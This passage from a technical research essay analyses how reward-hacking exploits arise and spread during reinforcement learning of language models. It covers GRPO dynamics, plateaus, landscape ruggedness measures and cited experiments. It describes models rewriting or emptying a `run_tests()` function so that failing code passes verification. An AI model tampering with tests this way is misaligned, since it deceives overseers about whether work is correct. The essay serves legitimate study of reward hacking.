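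The two right-hand columns give takeover times that are too short for very rare exploits. Under GRPO, a lone success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, however rare it was. Once $p$ is well below one in 16, the takeover time is again proportional to $1/p_0$, and the GRPO value in the last row rises from 100 to about 1,300. To match the replicator column from samples, training would have to give a rollout with a probability of one in 10,000 roughly 10,000 times the usual weight, and the clipping rules in PPO and GRPO are meant to prevent such large updates. Rad and colleagues also point out that a probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

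All three rules produce a plateau. The return always increases with $p$, but when $p$ is small, changing the logits barely affects it.

### An exploit that takes two choices

In the two-step example, the return can fall on the way to the exploit. If $p$ and $q$ rise together from zero, the return drops from 0.6 to 0.51 when both are 0.3, recovers to 0.6 when both are 0.6, and then climbs to 1. A forecaster who plotted only this path would report a valley.

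Fisher's objection to Wright applies here, because there is a path around the valley. With $p$ held at 0.1, raising $q$ always increases the return, since the model completes more of the exploits it starts. Once $q$ is above 0.6, starting the exploit gives a higher expected return than answering honestly, so raising $p$ also increases the return. Any policy that sometimes starts and sometimes finishes the exploit has such a path.

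Gradient ascent doesn't move directly toward it. If each decision has its own pair of logits, as before, the log-odds of starting change at a rate of $2p(1-p)(q-0.6)$ and the log-odds of finishing at $2pq(1-q)$. At $p = q = 0.1$, these rates are −0.090 and +0.018, so training lowers the log-odds of starting five times as fast as it raises the log-odds of finishing. Training also slows as $p$ falls, because both rates contain a factor of $p$. The finishing rate contains it because the model practises finishing only when it starts.

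Dividing one equation by the other eliminates time and gives the exact path. The probability of starting falls from 0.1 to about 0.0009, or one rollout in 1,150, by the time $q$ reaches 0.6, and then rises again. Numerical integration shows that $p$ passes one half at a time of about 6,700, in the units of the table above. A one-choice exploit with the same initial success rate of 1% and the same final benefit of 0.4 would take about 135. The return stays within 0.001 of 0.6 for more than four-fifths of the 6,700, so the reward curve looks as if training had settled permanently on honest answers.

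This delay depends strongly on $q$. If the model initially finishes 5% of the exploits it starts instead of 10%, the probability of starting one falls to about one in 530,000 before it recovers. At that rate, a run of 76,800 rollouts, the size Lyu and colleagues used, would contain 0.15 attempts on average. With exact gradients, the model would still eventually learn the exploit, but a real run would almost certainly end without another attempt.

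The honest policy is therefore a trap in practice, but it is not a strict local optimum, which would beat every nearby policy. If $p$ is exactly zero and $q$ is below 0.6, no nearby policy does better, so the honest policy is a local optimum in the ordinary sense. But changing $q$ there does not lower the return, and once $q$ exceeds 0.6, some nearby policies earn more. Researchers often call such traps local optima. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a problem with 100 actions, where the best earns 1.0 and the policy starts near a lesser peak worth 0.6. Standard training stayed at 0.6. The rewards have two peaks when the actions are arranged in a line, but the return is linear in the action probabilities, so it has no valley between them in the space of policies.

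A true valley appears if the policy cannot adjust the two decisions separately. Suppose one parameter sets the tendency to tamper with tests, so that $p$ always equals $q$. The policy can then only follow the path with the dip, and any policy that starts below 0.3 returns to honest answers and stays there. Müller and Montúfar note that true local optima can exist when a policy sees only part of the state or when its form is restricted. A language model can read what it has already written, so it can treat starting and finishing differently. But the two decisions share parameters, so an update that discourages starting might also make the model worse at finishing. Sharing can also help the exploit, because honest tasks that teach the model to write correct test functions raise $q$ without any attempts at the exploit.

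The example complicates forecasting because two exploits with the same propensity can take over at very different times. An exploit that the model starts 10% of the time and completes in a tenth of those cases has the same propensity as a one-step exploit that it produces 1% of the time. But training initially encourages the two-step exploit only if its completion rate $q$ exceeds the average honest reward. On hard problems where honest answers earn only 0.05, a completion rate of 10% is enough, and there is no initial decline. The same exploit can therefore spread on hard prompts while training suppresses it on easy ones.

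### How long a plateau can last

With more than two options, a common action's logit can grow faster than the best action's, even if the best action has a much larger advantage. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that each logit changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. If the honest answer, the failed exploit and the complete exploit in the coding example are separate options with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, the average reward is 0.55. The honest answer then has an advantage of 0.05 and the complete exploit has one of 0.45. But the honest answer is 90 times as common, so its logit grows ten times as fast. The honest answer has a positive advantage only because the failed exploits lower the average. Mei and Osband call this effect self-trapping.

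The starting probabilities can greatly affect how long training takes. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and a policy starts out choosing the worst one 94% of the time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) reports that if the policy initially chooses the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, it gets close to the optimum within 100 iterations. Mei and Osband found that with those two probabilities swapped, the policy first moves towards the second-best action and then needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it. Return is linear in the action probabilities in both cases, so there is no valley in either.

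In problems with many successive decisions, the wait can become astronomical. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. Training starts from a uniform policy, visits every situation and uses exact gradients, so neither rarity nor sampling noise can explain a delay. They prove that softmax policy gradient can still need at least

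$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

iterations to get reasonably close to the best return. Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of situations, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that the policy looks ahead.

The delay compounds along the chain, because learning each main situation takes at least on the order of T^1.5 iterations, where T is the number needed for the situation two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one situation takes 1,000 iterations, the situation two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the next two at the same spacing take 5.6 million and 13 billion. The proof uses learning rates small enough to guarantee that the return never falls, so training spends the whole time on plateaus and slopes. The bound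 describes a problem built to be hard, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. It also doesn't apply to natural policy gradient, which solves the same problem in a number of iterations that doesn't depend on the number of situations. Li and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the practical success of PPO, which is related to natural gradient methods.

Plateaus also arise when one network learns several tasks. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed a policy with two prompts and two actions, where each prompt has a different correct action. Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the success rates on the two prompts, and write $h_k$ for $J_k(1-J_k)$. Training then changes $J_1$ at the rate

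$$\dot J_1 = 2h_1^2 - h_1h_2,$$

and the equation for $J_2$ is the same with the roles exchanged. The first term is the one-choice law with $D = 1$. The second is interference from a parameter that both prompts share, which raises the probability of one action everywhere. With success rates of 10% and 30%, the weaker one falls at a rate of 0.003 while the stronger one rises at 0.069. The policy learns one task nearly completely before it makes progress on the other.

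This effect requires both the interference and the dependence on the policy's own samples. When Schaul and colleagues removed the shared parameter, the plateaus became much less common. When they used supervised learning, which shows the model the correct action even if the model would rarely choose it, the plateaus disappeared. In on-policy training from a low starting performance, 20% of runs went through a very flat plateau, where progress slowed to 0.00001 or less. With eight prompts and eight actions, training passed through several plateaus, each exponentially longer than the last.

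Similar interference occurs in language models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on 256 hard mathematics problems, either alone or mixed with 256 easier ones. Mixing in the easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on them alone. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem made progress on the hard one stall. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes a similar effect to most of the learning signal coming from problems the model can already solve. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of tasks of different lengths, that training can consist of long plateaus separated by rapid rises.

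These studies concern honest solutions, but an exploit competes with them for the same updates. Easy prompts in the mix could delay an exploit that earns reward only on hard prompts, and the exploit could spread quickly once the model has mastered the easy ones. If so, a forecast based on the hard prompts alone would put the onset too early.

### Measured reward surfaces

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) also measured return directly, in 27 standard environments from Gym, a collection of control tasks and video games. They changed each trained network's parameters along two random directions and plotted the resulting reward. Easy tasks tended to have broad, smooth peaks, while games with rare rewards had surfaces that were either flat or covered in noisy spikes. Along the direction of the policy gradient, many environments had cliffs, where the reward held steady or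 rose for a short distance and then dropped sharply. An older algorithm, A2C, often went over these cliffs, while PPO mostly avoided them.

A cliff is dangerous when a policy update is too large, but it doesn't imply a better peak beyond it. The plots also can't show that a valley blocks training, because they cover only two of thousands or millions of dimensions, and another direction may lead around the dip between two peaks. The two-step exploit above, for example, looks like a valley on one slice but has an uphill route on another.

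*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies robot control tasks where tiny differences in movement grow exponentially over time. If they grow faster than discounting shrinks later rewards, the return can be fractal, with irregularities at every scale and no gradient to follow. This doesn't carry over to a language model that writes answers of limited length. There are finitely many possible answers, and the return on a prompt is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward. If the network's outputs vary smoothly with its parameters, so does this sum, even if changing a single character can turn a working exploit into a crash.

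The few later measurements on language models concern reward on ordinary tasks rather than exploits. *Magistral* (2025) plots a language model's reward on a plane chosen to capture most of the movement of its weights during reinforcement learning. Training moved the weights mainly within a low-dimensional space, and reward rose with the logarithm of output length. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that on some tasks, most random changes to a pretrained model's weights improve its accuracy, so the model is not at a peak on those tasks.

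In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that the reward surface around a model changed during training from something like a plateau to something like a peak. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on the number game Countdown. At several checkpoints, they made random changes of various sizes to the weights, 300 at each size. Around the original model, the average reward hardly depended on the size of the change, although individual results spread out more as the changes grew. After 100 iterations, larger changes clearly lowered the average reward, and after 500 the drop was steeper.

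Dailey and colleagues trained a model with an evolution strategy, which creates 30 randomly altered copies of the model at each iteration and moves the weights towards the better copies and away from the worse ones. For much of the run, every copy performed worse than the original, yet the combined update improved the model, so it was not at a peak. In a space with billions of dimensions, a large random change moves mostly in harmful directions, and it harms every copy by nearly the same amount. The copies still differ slightly in how far they move in the useful direction, and the weighted average of their changes recovers that direction. Much smaller changes sometimes did produce better copies. Even if every sampled neighbour performs worse, the model may therefore be on a slope rather than at a local optimum.

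## What ruggedness measures can and cannot say about exploits

Landscape researchers use several numbers to summarise how hard a landscape is to search. If one of them worked on reward functions, a forecaster could compute it before training to identify tasks where an exploit will come late. Most apply to the space of single answers, where one step is an edit and the height is the reward. They need only a verifier and a rule for making edits, so they are easy to try. But they describe the typical parts of a landscape, so they may miss an exploit that is a single unusual point.

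### Correlation between neighbours

The most common measure starts with a random walk. Take any candidate, change it at random, change the result at random, and so on, recording the scores $f_1, f_2, \dots$ whether or not they improve. The *autocorrelation* at distance $k$ is the correlation between scores that are $k$ steps apart:

$$\rho(k) = \frac{E[f_t f_{t+k}] - E[f_t]\,E[f_{t+k}]}{\text{Var}(f_t)}.$$

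In *Fitness Landscape of the Cellular Automata Majority Problem*, Verel, Collard and colleagues (2007) credit Edward Weinberger with the measure and with a summary of it called the *correlation length*, $\tau = -1/\ln\rho(1)$, where $\rho(1)$ is the one-step autocorrelation. If the autocorrelation decays exponentially, $\tau$ is the number of steps it takes to fall to about 0.37. A one-step autocorrelation of 0.9 gives a correlation length of 9.5 steps, and 0.5 gives 1.4. A longer correlation length means a smoother landscape. One walk represents the whole landscape only if the landscape has the same statistics everywhere.

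Researchers usually test ruggedness measures on Stuart Kauffman's *NK model*, which has adjustable ruggedness. A candidate is a string of $N$ bits. Each bit makes a random contribution that depends on its own value and on $K$ other bits, and the score is the average contribution. $K$ sets the amount of epistasis. With $K = 0$, a search can optimise each bit separately, and there is one peak. With $K = N-1$, flipping one bit redraws every contribution, which gives the fully random landscape mentioned earlier in connection with Wright and Fisher's dispute. For intermediate $K$, a flip leaves an average share of $1-(K+1)/N$ of the contributions unchanged, which equals the one-step autocorrelation.

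In *Local Optima Networks and the Performance of Iterated Local Search*, Daolio, Ochoa and colleagues (2012) generated 30 landscapes of 18 bits for each of nine values of $K$. Their search algorithm climbs to a peak, flips two bits, climbs again, and keeps the new peak if it is higher. The table combines their averages with autocorrelations from the formula above.

| $K$ | One-step autocorrelation | Correlation length | Local optima | Evaluations to find the best string |
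|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 5.5 | 43 | 21,600 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 221 | 83,900 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1,669 | 518,000 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.8 | 5,270 | 2,760,000 |
| 17 | 0 | 0 | 13,801 | 7,930,000 |

Within this family, ruggedness tracks average search time very well but is much less reliable for a single landscape. At $K = 12$, the standard deviation of search time across landscapes is 5.4 million evaluations, about twice the mean, even though all the landscapes have the same expected autocorrelation.

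Researchers can also measure epistasis directly by counting how many pairs of changes show reciprocal sign epistasis. In *Human search in a fitness landscape*, Vuculescu, Pedersen and colleagues (2019) warn against using the total amount of interaction as a measure of difficulty. Some interactions help a search and others hinder it, and the ratio of $K$ to $N$ doesn't show whether a problem is built from interacting modules. Such problems can steadily lead a local search to the wrong peak.

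The number of peaks can be misleading too. Stephens, in *"Effective" Fitness Landscapes for Evolutionary Systems*, shows this with two extreme cases. A landscape that is flat except for a single high point is hard for almost any method, while a "porcupine" function, which has as many peaks as possible, can be easy.

### Plateaus

Neutrality measures describe landscapes where most changes leave the score the same. The *neutral degree* of a candidate is the number of its neighbours with the same score, and a landscape is neutral if many candidates have a high neutral degree. The coding task with the `run_tests()` loophole probably fits this description, since most small edits to a failing program either break it or leave its reward at 0.5. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025), a study of automatic software testing, computes six landscape measures partly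 because ruggedness alone may not describe plateaus. Autocorrelation is undefined if every score on the walk is the same, because the variance is then zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

A plateau can contain information about where to find higher scores. In *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality*, Verel, Collard and Clergue (2007) walk along a plateau, record the best score among the neighbours at each step, and compute the autocorrelation of those scores. On random logic problems, where the aim is to satisfy as many conditions as possible, the correlation length was around 2 steps with 16 variables and 5 with 64. The exits from these plateaus were not scattered at random, so a search could in principle use the pattern. An isolated exploit has no such pattern around it beyond its immediate neighbours.

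Large plateaus also make a landscape hard to sample. In their longer paper, Verel and colleagues studied the search for a rule by which a row of cells, each using only the states of its near neighbours, can determine whether the row began with more ones or more zeros. Earlier evolutionary searches had found high-performing rules in only nine of 300 runs. Verel and colleagues learned little from sampling the whole landscape because so much of it was flat, so they explored the region around the best rules that other researchers had already found. This approach requires a known solution to start from, so it cannot be used for an exploit that nobody has discovered.

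### Measures that need to know the answer

*Fitness-distance correlation* asks whether candidates get better as they get closer to the best one. For a sample of candidates with scores $f_i$ and distances $d_i$ to the nearest global optimum, it is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two. Terry Jones, who proposed it, sorted problems into three classes by thresholds that he set from experience:

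- At −0.15 or below, the problem is straightforward, because scores rise towards the optimum.
- Between −0.15 and 0.15 it is difficult, because distance and score are nearly unrelated.
- At 0.15 or above it is misleading, because scores rise as the search moves away from the optimum.

Vuculescu and colleagues report that NK landscapes fall in the straightforward class up to about $K = 3$, after which the correlation quickly approaches zero. The middle class therefore covers a wide range of difficulty. For example, Daolio and colleagues' search took over 90 times as long at $K = 17$ as at $K = 4$. A value near zero is even less informative on a landscape with plateaus, because neutral paths may connect what look like separate peaks.

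The decisive problem with using fitness-distance correlation to predict exploits is that someone has to supply the location of the optimum. Verel and colleagues say that the measure is not predictive for this reason. Suppose that answers are strings of 18 bits and that the honest solution, all zeros, scores 1. Each 1 in the string lowers the score by 1/18, but the verifier mistakenly scores the string of all ones at 1.2, which makes it the exploit. A forecaster who takes the honest solution to be the optimum gets a correlation of −1.00 over the whole space, the value for the easiest search. A forecaster who knows about the exploit gets +1.00. Both are correct, since the landscape leads a local search to the honest solution and away from the exploit, but the first forecaster has no sign that an exploit exists.

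*Local optima networks* keep more of the landscape's structure than a single number can. Each local optimum is a node, and links show how easily a search moves from one to another. *Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Verel and colleagues, 2014) describes two kinds of link. The first is weighted by the chance that a random change to a candidate that leads uphill to one optimum produces a candidate that leads uphill to another. The second counts the candidates within one or two changes of the first optimum that lead uphill to the other. The second kind takes less computation and gives a sparser network.

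Daolio and colleagues tested whether such networks predict search time. Four network measures explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of search time across their landscapes, excluding four landscapes that the search never solved. Predictions were still typically off by a factor of about 2.4 in either direction. One of the two most important measures was the average path length to the global optimum, which again requires knowing where the optimum is. The other three measures don't require this, and Daolio and colleagues suggest estimating them by sampling on larger problems.

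These experiments enumerated every string, and the largest feasible size was 18 bits, or 262,144 candidates. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are ten billion possible two-token answers. If enumeration were feasible, it would reveal every exploit directly, so there would be no need to infer anything from a network.

In NK landscapes, higher peaks also tend to have larger catchment areas, with a rank correlation above 0.8, so Ochoa and colleagues expect hill-climbing to find good peaks more easily than poor ones. A faulty verifier need not have this property. An exploit scores highly because of a verifier error, and nothing makes scores rise as answers get closer to it.

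### A test with an isolated exploit

Suppose an exploit makes up one in 100,000 of the answers that a random walk visits in the long run. By the first-hit formula, a walk of 10,000 points has about a 9.5% chance of visiting it if the points are independent. Successive points on a walk are similar, which can lower that chance, but it can't exceed 10% because the expected number of visits is 0.1. So at least 90% of the time, the recorded scores and every measure computed from them are exactly what they would have been without the exploit.

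Even if a walk hits the exploit, the estimated autocorrelation may change very little. Suppose a smooth landscape has a one-step autocorrelation of 0.9 and the exploit scores five standard deviations above the mean. One hit in 10,000 points lowers the estimate to about 0.898, a change smaller than its standard error of about 0.004. On an otherwise flat landscape, a hit has a large effect, but the result is no more useful. The autocorrelation is undefined if the walk misses the exploit and almost exactly zero if it hits the exploit once, which is the same value as for a completely random landscape. Stephens likewise assigns an isolated optimum a correlation length of zero, because nothing elsewhere in the landscape indicates that it exists.

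A longer walk would fix this but make the measure redundant, because once the walk reaches the exploit, the forecaster can count how often it occurs.

Theory confirms how little a blind search has to go on. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) cites a proof that any method that learns only from scores needs $2^{n-1} + 0.5$ evaluations on average, in the worst case, to find one special string of $n$ bits. For 18 bits, that is half the space. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, extends this kind of result to searches for programs. The *coupling width* $\kappa$ of a problem is the largest number of choices that must all change at once before the score moves. If each choice has $d$ options and $m$ of the combinations improve the score, a search by score alone has to try on the order of

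$$\frac{(d-1)^{\kappa}}{m}$$

candidates in the worst case. With eight options per choice and one combination that works, this is about 17,000 for five coupled choices and 280 million for ten.

Coupling width comes closer than autocorrelation to measuring what makes an exploit hard to reach, but both describe a search that starts with no knowledge. Silva also proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of structure built into the search can at most halve the candidates left to try. A pretrained language model has a great deal of structure built in, while random edits have none, so the same exploit can be isolated for one search and common for the other. The exploit's propensity captures this difference, unlike the ruggedness of the space of programs.

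### A limit on all general measures

*A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization* (He, Reeves and colleagues, 2007) shows that there is a limit to how far a better measure could succeed where these fail. It defines difficulty measures formally and proves that, in general, no predictive measure can run in polynomial time unless certain assumptions of complexity theory are wrong. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The result covers approximate measures as well as exact ones.

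Measuring how difficult a search is can be as hard as deciding whether a logic formula has a solution. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 to any assignment of true and false that satisfies the formula and also sets 20 extra variables to true, and gives 0 to all others. If the formula has no solution, every answer gets 0, so the first one tried is already optimal and the search is trivially short. If it has a solution, at most one answer in about a million gets the reward, and a blind search will take very long. Even a crude measure of difficulty would separate these two cases, and so decide whether the formula has a solution. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Deciding whether a verifier accepts any wrong answer can be the same kind of problem.

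The theorem concerns measures that must work on every function. It does not rule out measures that work on a restricted class, and some classes are easy, such as the NK model with $K = 0$. Silva points out that problems are also easy when the interactions between variables form a network close to a tree, because even large ones can then feasibly be solved exactly. Nobody has shown whether the verifiers that developers write for coding or mathematics form a manageable class. A measure could also be right about most of these verifiers and badly wrong about a few.

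Forecasters can also ask whether a given policy will find an exploit within a given number of rollouts, which is an easier question than the one the theorem covers. Sampling that many rollouts takes time proportional to their number, so the question is tractable, though answering it may take a lot of compute.

### Where landscape measures work

Biologists get good results from these measures on landscapes they have measured nearly completely. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (Huang, Zhou and Li, 2025) presents software that computes 20 features of ruggedness, epistasis, neutrality and navigability. GraphFLA processes a million variants in 20 seconds, while two existing tools took more than three hours and more than five hours. Huang and colleagues applied it to over 5,300 landscapes of DNA, RNA and proteins, 155 of which include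 every combination of the mutations under study.

They used Evo2, a model trained on 9.3 trillion DNA base pairs, to rank the variants in those 155 landscapes by fitness. Half of the 20 landscape features had a rank correlation stronger than 0.6 with Evo2's accuracy. The model did worse where the landscape was more rugged, more epistatic, more neutral or less navigable. A second experiment tested search methods on 20 protein landscapes. A simple greedy search easily reached nearly the best variant on smooth landscapes but did poorly on rugged ones. Epistasis also reduced the performance of methods that used machine learning to choose the next variants, though it affected the more advanced ones less. Ruggedness therefore predicts how well a search will do on average across many real landscapes.

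The robustness tests are more relevant to exploits, because a forecaster sees only a tiny share of the possible answers. Huang and colleagues deleted half of the variants from an NK landscape with 15 bits and $K = 7$. The share of reciprocal sign epistasis barely changed, from 0.189 to 0.177, but autocorrelation fell from 0.115 to 0.055. (The formula for NK landscapes gives an autocorrelation of 0.47 for this landscape, so GraphFLA must compute it in some other way.) The features also stayed close to their true values in a sparse sample of 1,804 of the 32,768 variants, but Huang and colleagues had drawn that sample from around the global optimum.

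Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, apply the idea to a system in which a language model rewrites algorithms. The system keeps a population of 20 and evaluates up to 2,000 candidates per run. They treat two algorithms as neighbours if the model generated one from the other, because programs have no natural distance between them. Across six tasks and six models from 2024 or earlier, they describe the landscapes as rugged, with many local optima of similar quality. When the task was to design heuristics for problems such as route planning, about 80% of the algorithms scored in the best fifth of the range. When it was to fit a formula to bacterial growth data, 98% were far from the best.

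Liu and colleagues call the landscape rugged based on plots. They measured how densely the algorithms were connected and clustered, but not autocorrelation. Their definition of a neighbour is still more suitable for exploits, since it reflects what the model produces. It also makes the landscape depend on the model as well as the task. On the same route-planning task, the density of connections differed by a factor of three between models. A run of 2,000 evaluations has only a 2% chance of including an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 candidates.

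*SAGE* (2026), a method for improving prompts, measures the distance between prompts by comparing vectors that represent their content, and estimates how the correlation between the prompts' accuracies falls with distance. The estimate uses 58 to 96 prompts per task, all from the pool of best performers, so it describes only the region the search had already reached.

Some researchers use ruggedness to adjust a search while it runs. *Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization with Order-Invariant Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects the solutions from the last ten iterations and correlates the distance between pairs with the difference in their scores. If the correlation is low, the algorithm strengthens the penalty on policy changes to avoid settling too early on a poor local optimum. This consistently improved results on one family of problems. Recent samples are enough for this method because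 it only requires an estimate of ruggedness around the current policy.

### Ruggedness and the onset of exploits

No published study appears to measure ruggedness on a task with a known exploit and compare it with the exploit's onset. The idea that exploits emerge later under more rugged reward functions is therefore untested. A fair test would compare exploits that start with the same propensity and acceptance rate but lie in landscapes of different ruggedness. Otherwise, a late onset might only mean that the exploit was rare.

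The closest result on ruggedness and timing concerns a useful strategy rather than an exploit. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), agents search NK landscapes and can learn to copy the solutions of others. They tended to discover copying earlier on less rugged landscapes, and at $K = 11$ they struggled to discover it at all. Agents that first trained at $K = 3$ until they had learned to copy, which took about 1,000 rounds, then learned well at $K = 11$. So ruggedness can delay the discovery of a behaviour, at least when an agent starts without knowledge. It is unclear how much this applies to a pretrained model.

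Any measure of the reward function alone is also limited in predicting when an exploit will appear, because Deng and colleagues found that onset depends on the whole training recipe. Two recipes that differ only in their settings have the same verifier and space of answers, so their ruggedness is the same even if exploits appear at different times.

A simpler statistic has done better so far. In experiments with planted biases, Wang and colleagues compared how often successful and unsuccessful answers used each shortcut during the first 60 training steps, before any hacking was visible. The *odds ratio* divides the odds of the shortcut among successful answers by its odds among unsuccessful ones, so a value above 1 means that successful answers use the shortcut more often. Hacking began at steps 478 and 460 in the two runs with the lowest ratios (0.53 and 0.57), and at steps 68 and 116 in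 the two with the highest (1.02 and 1.09). Across all six runs with hacking, the rank correlation between ratio and onset is −0.83.

Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a shortcut along with the good answers that happen to contain it. Their explanation concerns how the exploit relates to honest success, whereas ruggedness describes how scores vary between neighbouring answers. Six runs is a small sample, and it excludes the two settings where hacking never appeared. The odds ratio also does not account for how common a shortcut is, and computing it requires 60 training steps and a shortcut that someone has already identified.

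## How a rare exploit is amplified and what competes with it

A single rewarded exploit changes the policy very little. The exploit becomes dominant only if it keeps appearing in later rollouts and keeps receiving more reward than the other answers to the same prompts. How quickly that happens depends on how common the exploit is at the start and how often the model can earn the reward by doing the task as intended.

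### The same exploit on hard and easy prompts

Suppose that the reward is either 1 or 0, and that a share $q$ of the answers to a prompt earn it. The mean reward is then $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so GRPO produces only two possible advantages, which Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes as

$$A_{\text{rewarded}} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}, \qquad A_{\text{unrewarded}} = -\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

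A rewarded exploit has an advantage of 2.0 on a hard prompt where 20% of answers earn the reward, and 0.73 on an easy prompt where 65% do. Each success therefore counts 2.7 times as much on the hard prompt.

Failed attempts matter too. If the verifier accepts an exploit with probability $a$, the average advantage over all attempts is

$$a\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} - (1-a)\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} = \frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

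Training therefore directly reinforces an exploit only if it is accepted more often than the model's answers in general. If an exploit works half the time, training directly reinforces it on the hard prompt but not on the easy one.

| | Hard prompt, $q = 0.2$ | Easy prompt, $q = 0.65$ |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of a rewarded answer | 2.0 | 0.73 |
| Advantage of an unrewarded answer | −0.50 | −1.36 |
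| Average advantage of an exploit that works half the time | 0.75 | −0.31 |
| Scale of the whole update, $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The last row comes from a derivation in *Goldilocks RL* (2026), which shows that the total update on a prompt scales with $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. By this measure, the exploit gets a larger share of the update on a hard prompt, but the total update is no larger. In a group of 16, about three answers earn the reward on the hard prompt and about ten on the easy one, so a lone exploit gets roughly a third of the positive push on the hard prompt and a tenth on the easy one. Lyu and colleagues saw exploits take hold only on hard prompts when they trained against real judges.

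These numbers change as the exploit spreads, because its successes raise $q$. Once 90% of answers earn the reward, a rewarded answer has an advantage of only 0.33, while an unrewarded one has −3.0, so training mostly suppresses honest failures. The rising average also makes it harder for a second exploit to displace the first, because the second must be accepted more often than the answers that now fill the group. In the runs where Lyu and colleagues saw one pattern replace another, the later pattern was accepted more often.

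### Exploits against correct answers

A correct answer and a successful exploit earn the same reward, so the advantage alone can't determine which one wins. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study the *hacked share*, the fraction of accepted answers that are exploits. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer, and a policy that follows the exact gradient. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in parameter space that make correct answers, exploits and rejected answers more likely. The hacked share $h$ grows if and only if

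$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term, *leakage*, is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct answers. The second, which Moya and colleagues call *hack bias*, is never negative and grows as exploits become more common.

In the simplest case, a prompt has one correct answer, one exploit and one rejected answer, each with its own logit. Leakage is −1 and hack bias is $2h$, so the hacked share grows only if it is already above one half. Suppose the model exploits a prompt 1% of the time. With the exploit and its reward held fixed, training favours the correct answer if the model gives it 2% of the time, but favours the exploit if the model gives the correct answer only 0.5% of the time.

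An exploit that works on every problem has a further advantage. An empty `run_tests()` is the same text each time, whereas each problem needs its own solution. Suppose 100 equally weighted prompts share one exploit logit but each has its own logit for the correct answer. Training then raises the exploit's logit faster than a correct answer's whenever the exploit is more than a hundredth as common as that answer. This is an extreme case, since problem-solving skill also carries over between problems.

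Hacking can start to reduce correctness well before exploits become the majority. If the acceptance rate rises from 40% to 50% while the hacked share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 40%, correct answers fall from 36% of all answers to 30%. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls at some point in training if and only if, at some moment, the shift towards exploits removes more correct answers than rising acceptance adds.

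The path that gradient updates take affects whether a rare exploit is amplified. Mroueh's analysis instead assumes that each GRPO iteration finds the best policy subject to a penalty for departing from a reference model. The probabilities of all accepted answers to a prompt then grow by the same factor, so if exploits start as 1% of the accepted answers, they remain 1%, however high the reward climbs. Exploits can take over only through effects that this idealisation leaves out, such as common answers growing faster or updates on one prompt affecting another.

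The most direct evidence of competition comes from an experiment that reduced the rewards for honest work. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models of three and four billion parameters on LeetCode problems with the `run_tests()` loophole. On medium and hard problems, both models went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds. In roughly the first ten steps, many answers rewrote the test function but included checks that the model's own code then failed. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. They then returned to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and exploits came to dominate.

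This resembles the two-choice exploit analysed earlier, where the model starts the exploit less often until it is good enough at finishing it. Wu and Tang suggest that the model learns more about what will pass from the honest phase. Alternatively, the print version may have been present but rare from the start and needed 25 steps to spread. The published rates don't separate the two versions at each step, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

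To test whether scarce honest reward caused the return to hacking, Wu and Tang capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10. Lower caps shortened the honest phase and made hacking take over sooner in both models, the four-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B. The problems were the same throughout, so their difficulty can't explain the change. When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems with no cap, Phi-4-mini never returned to hacking, but Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer of the problems, still did.

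### Which reward errors attract probability

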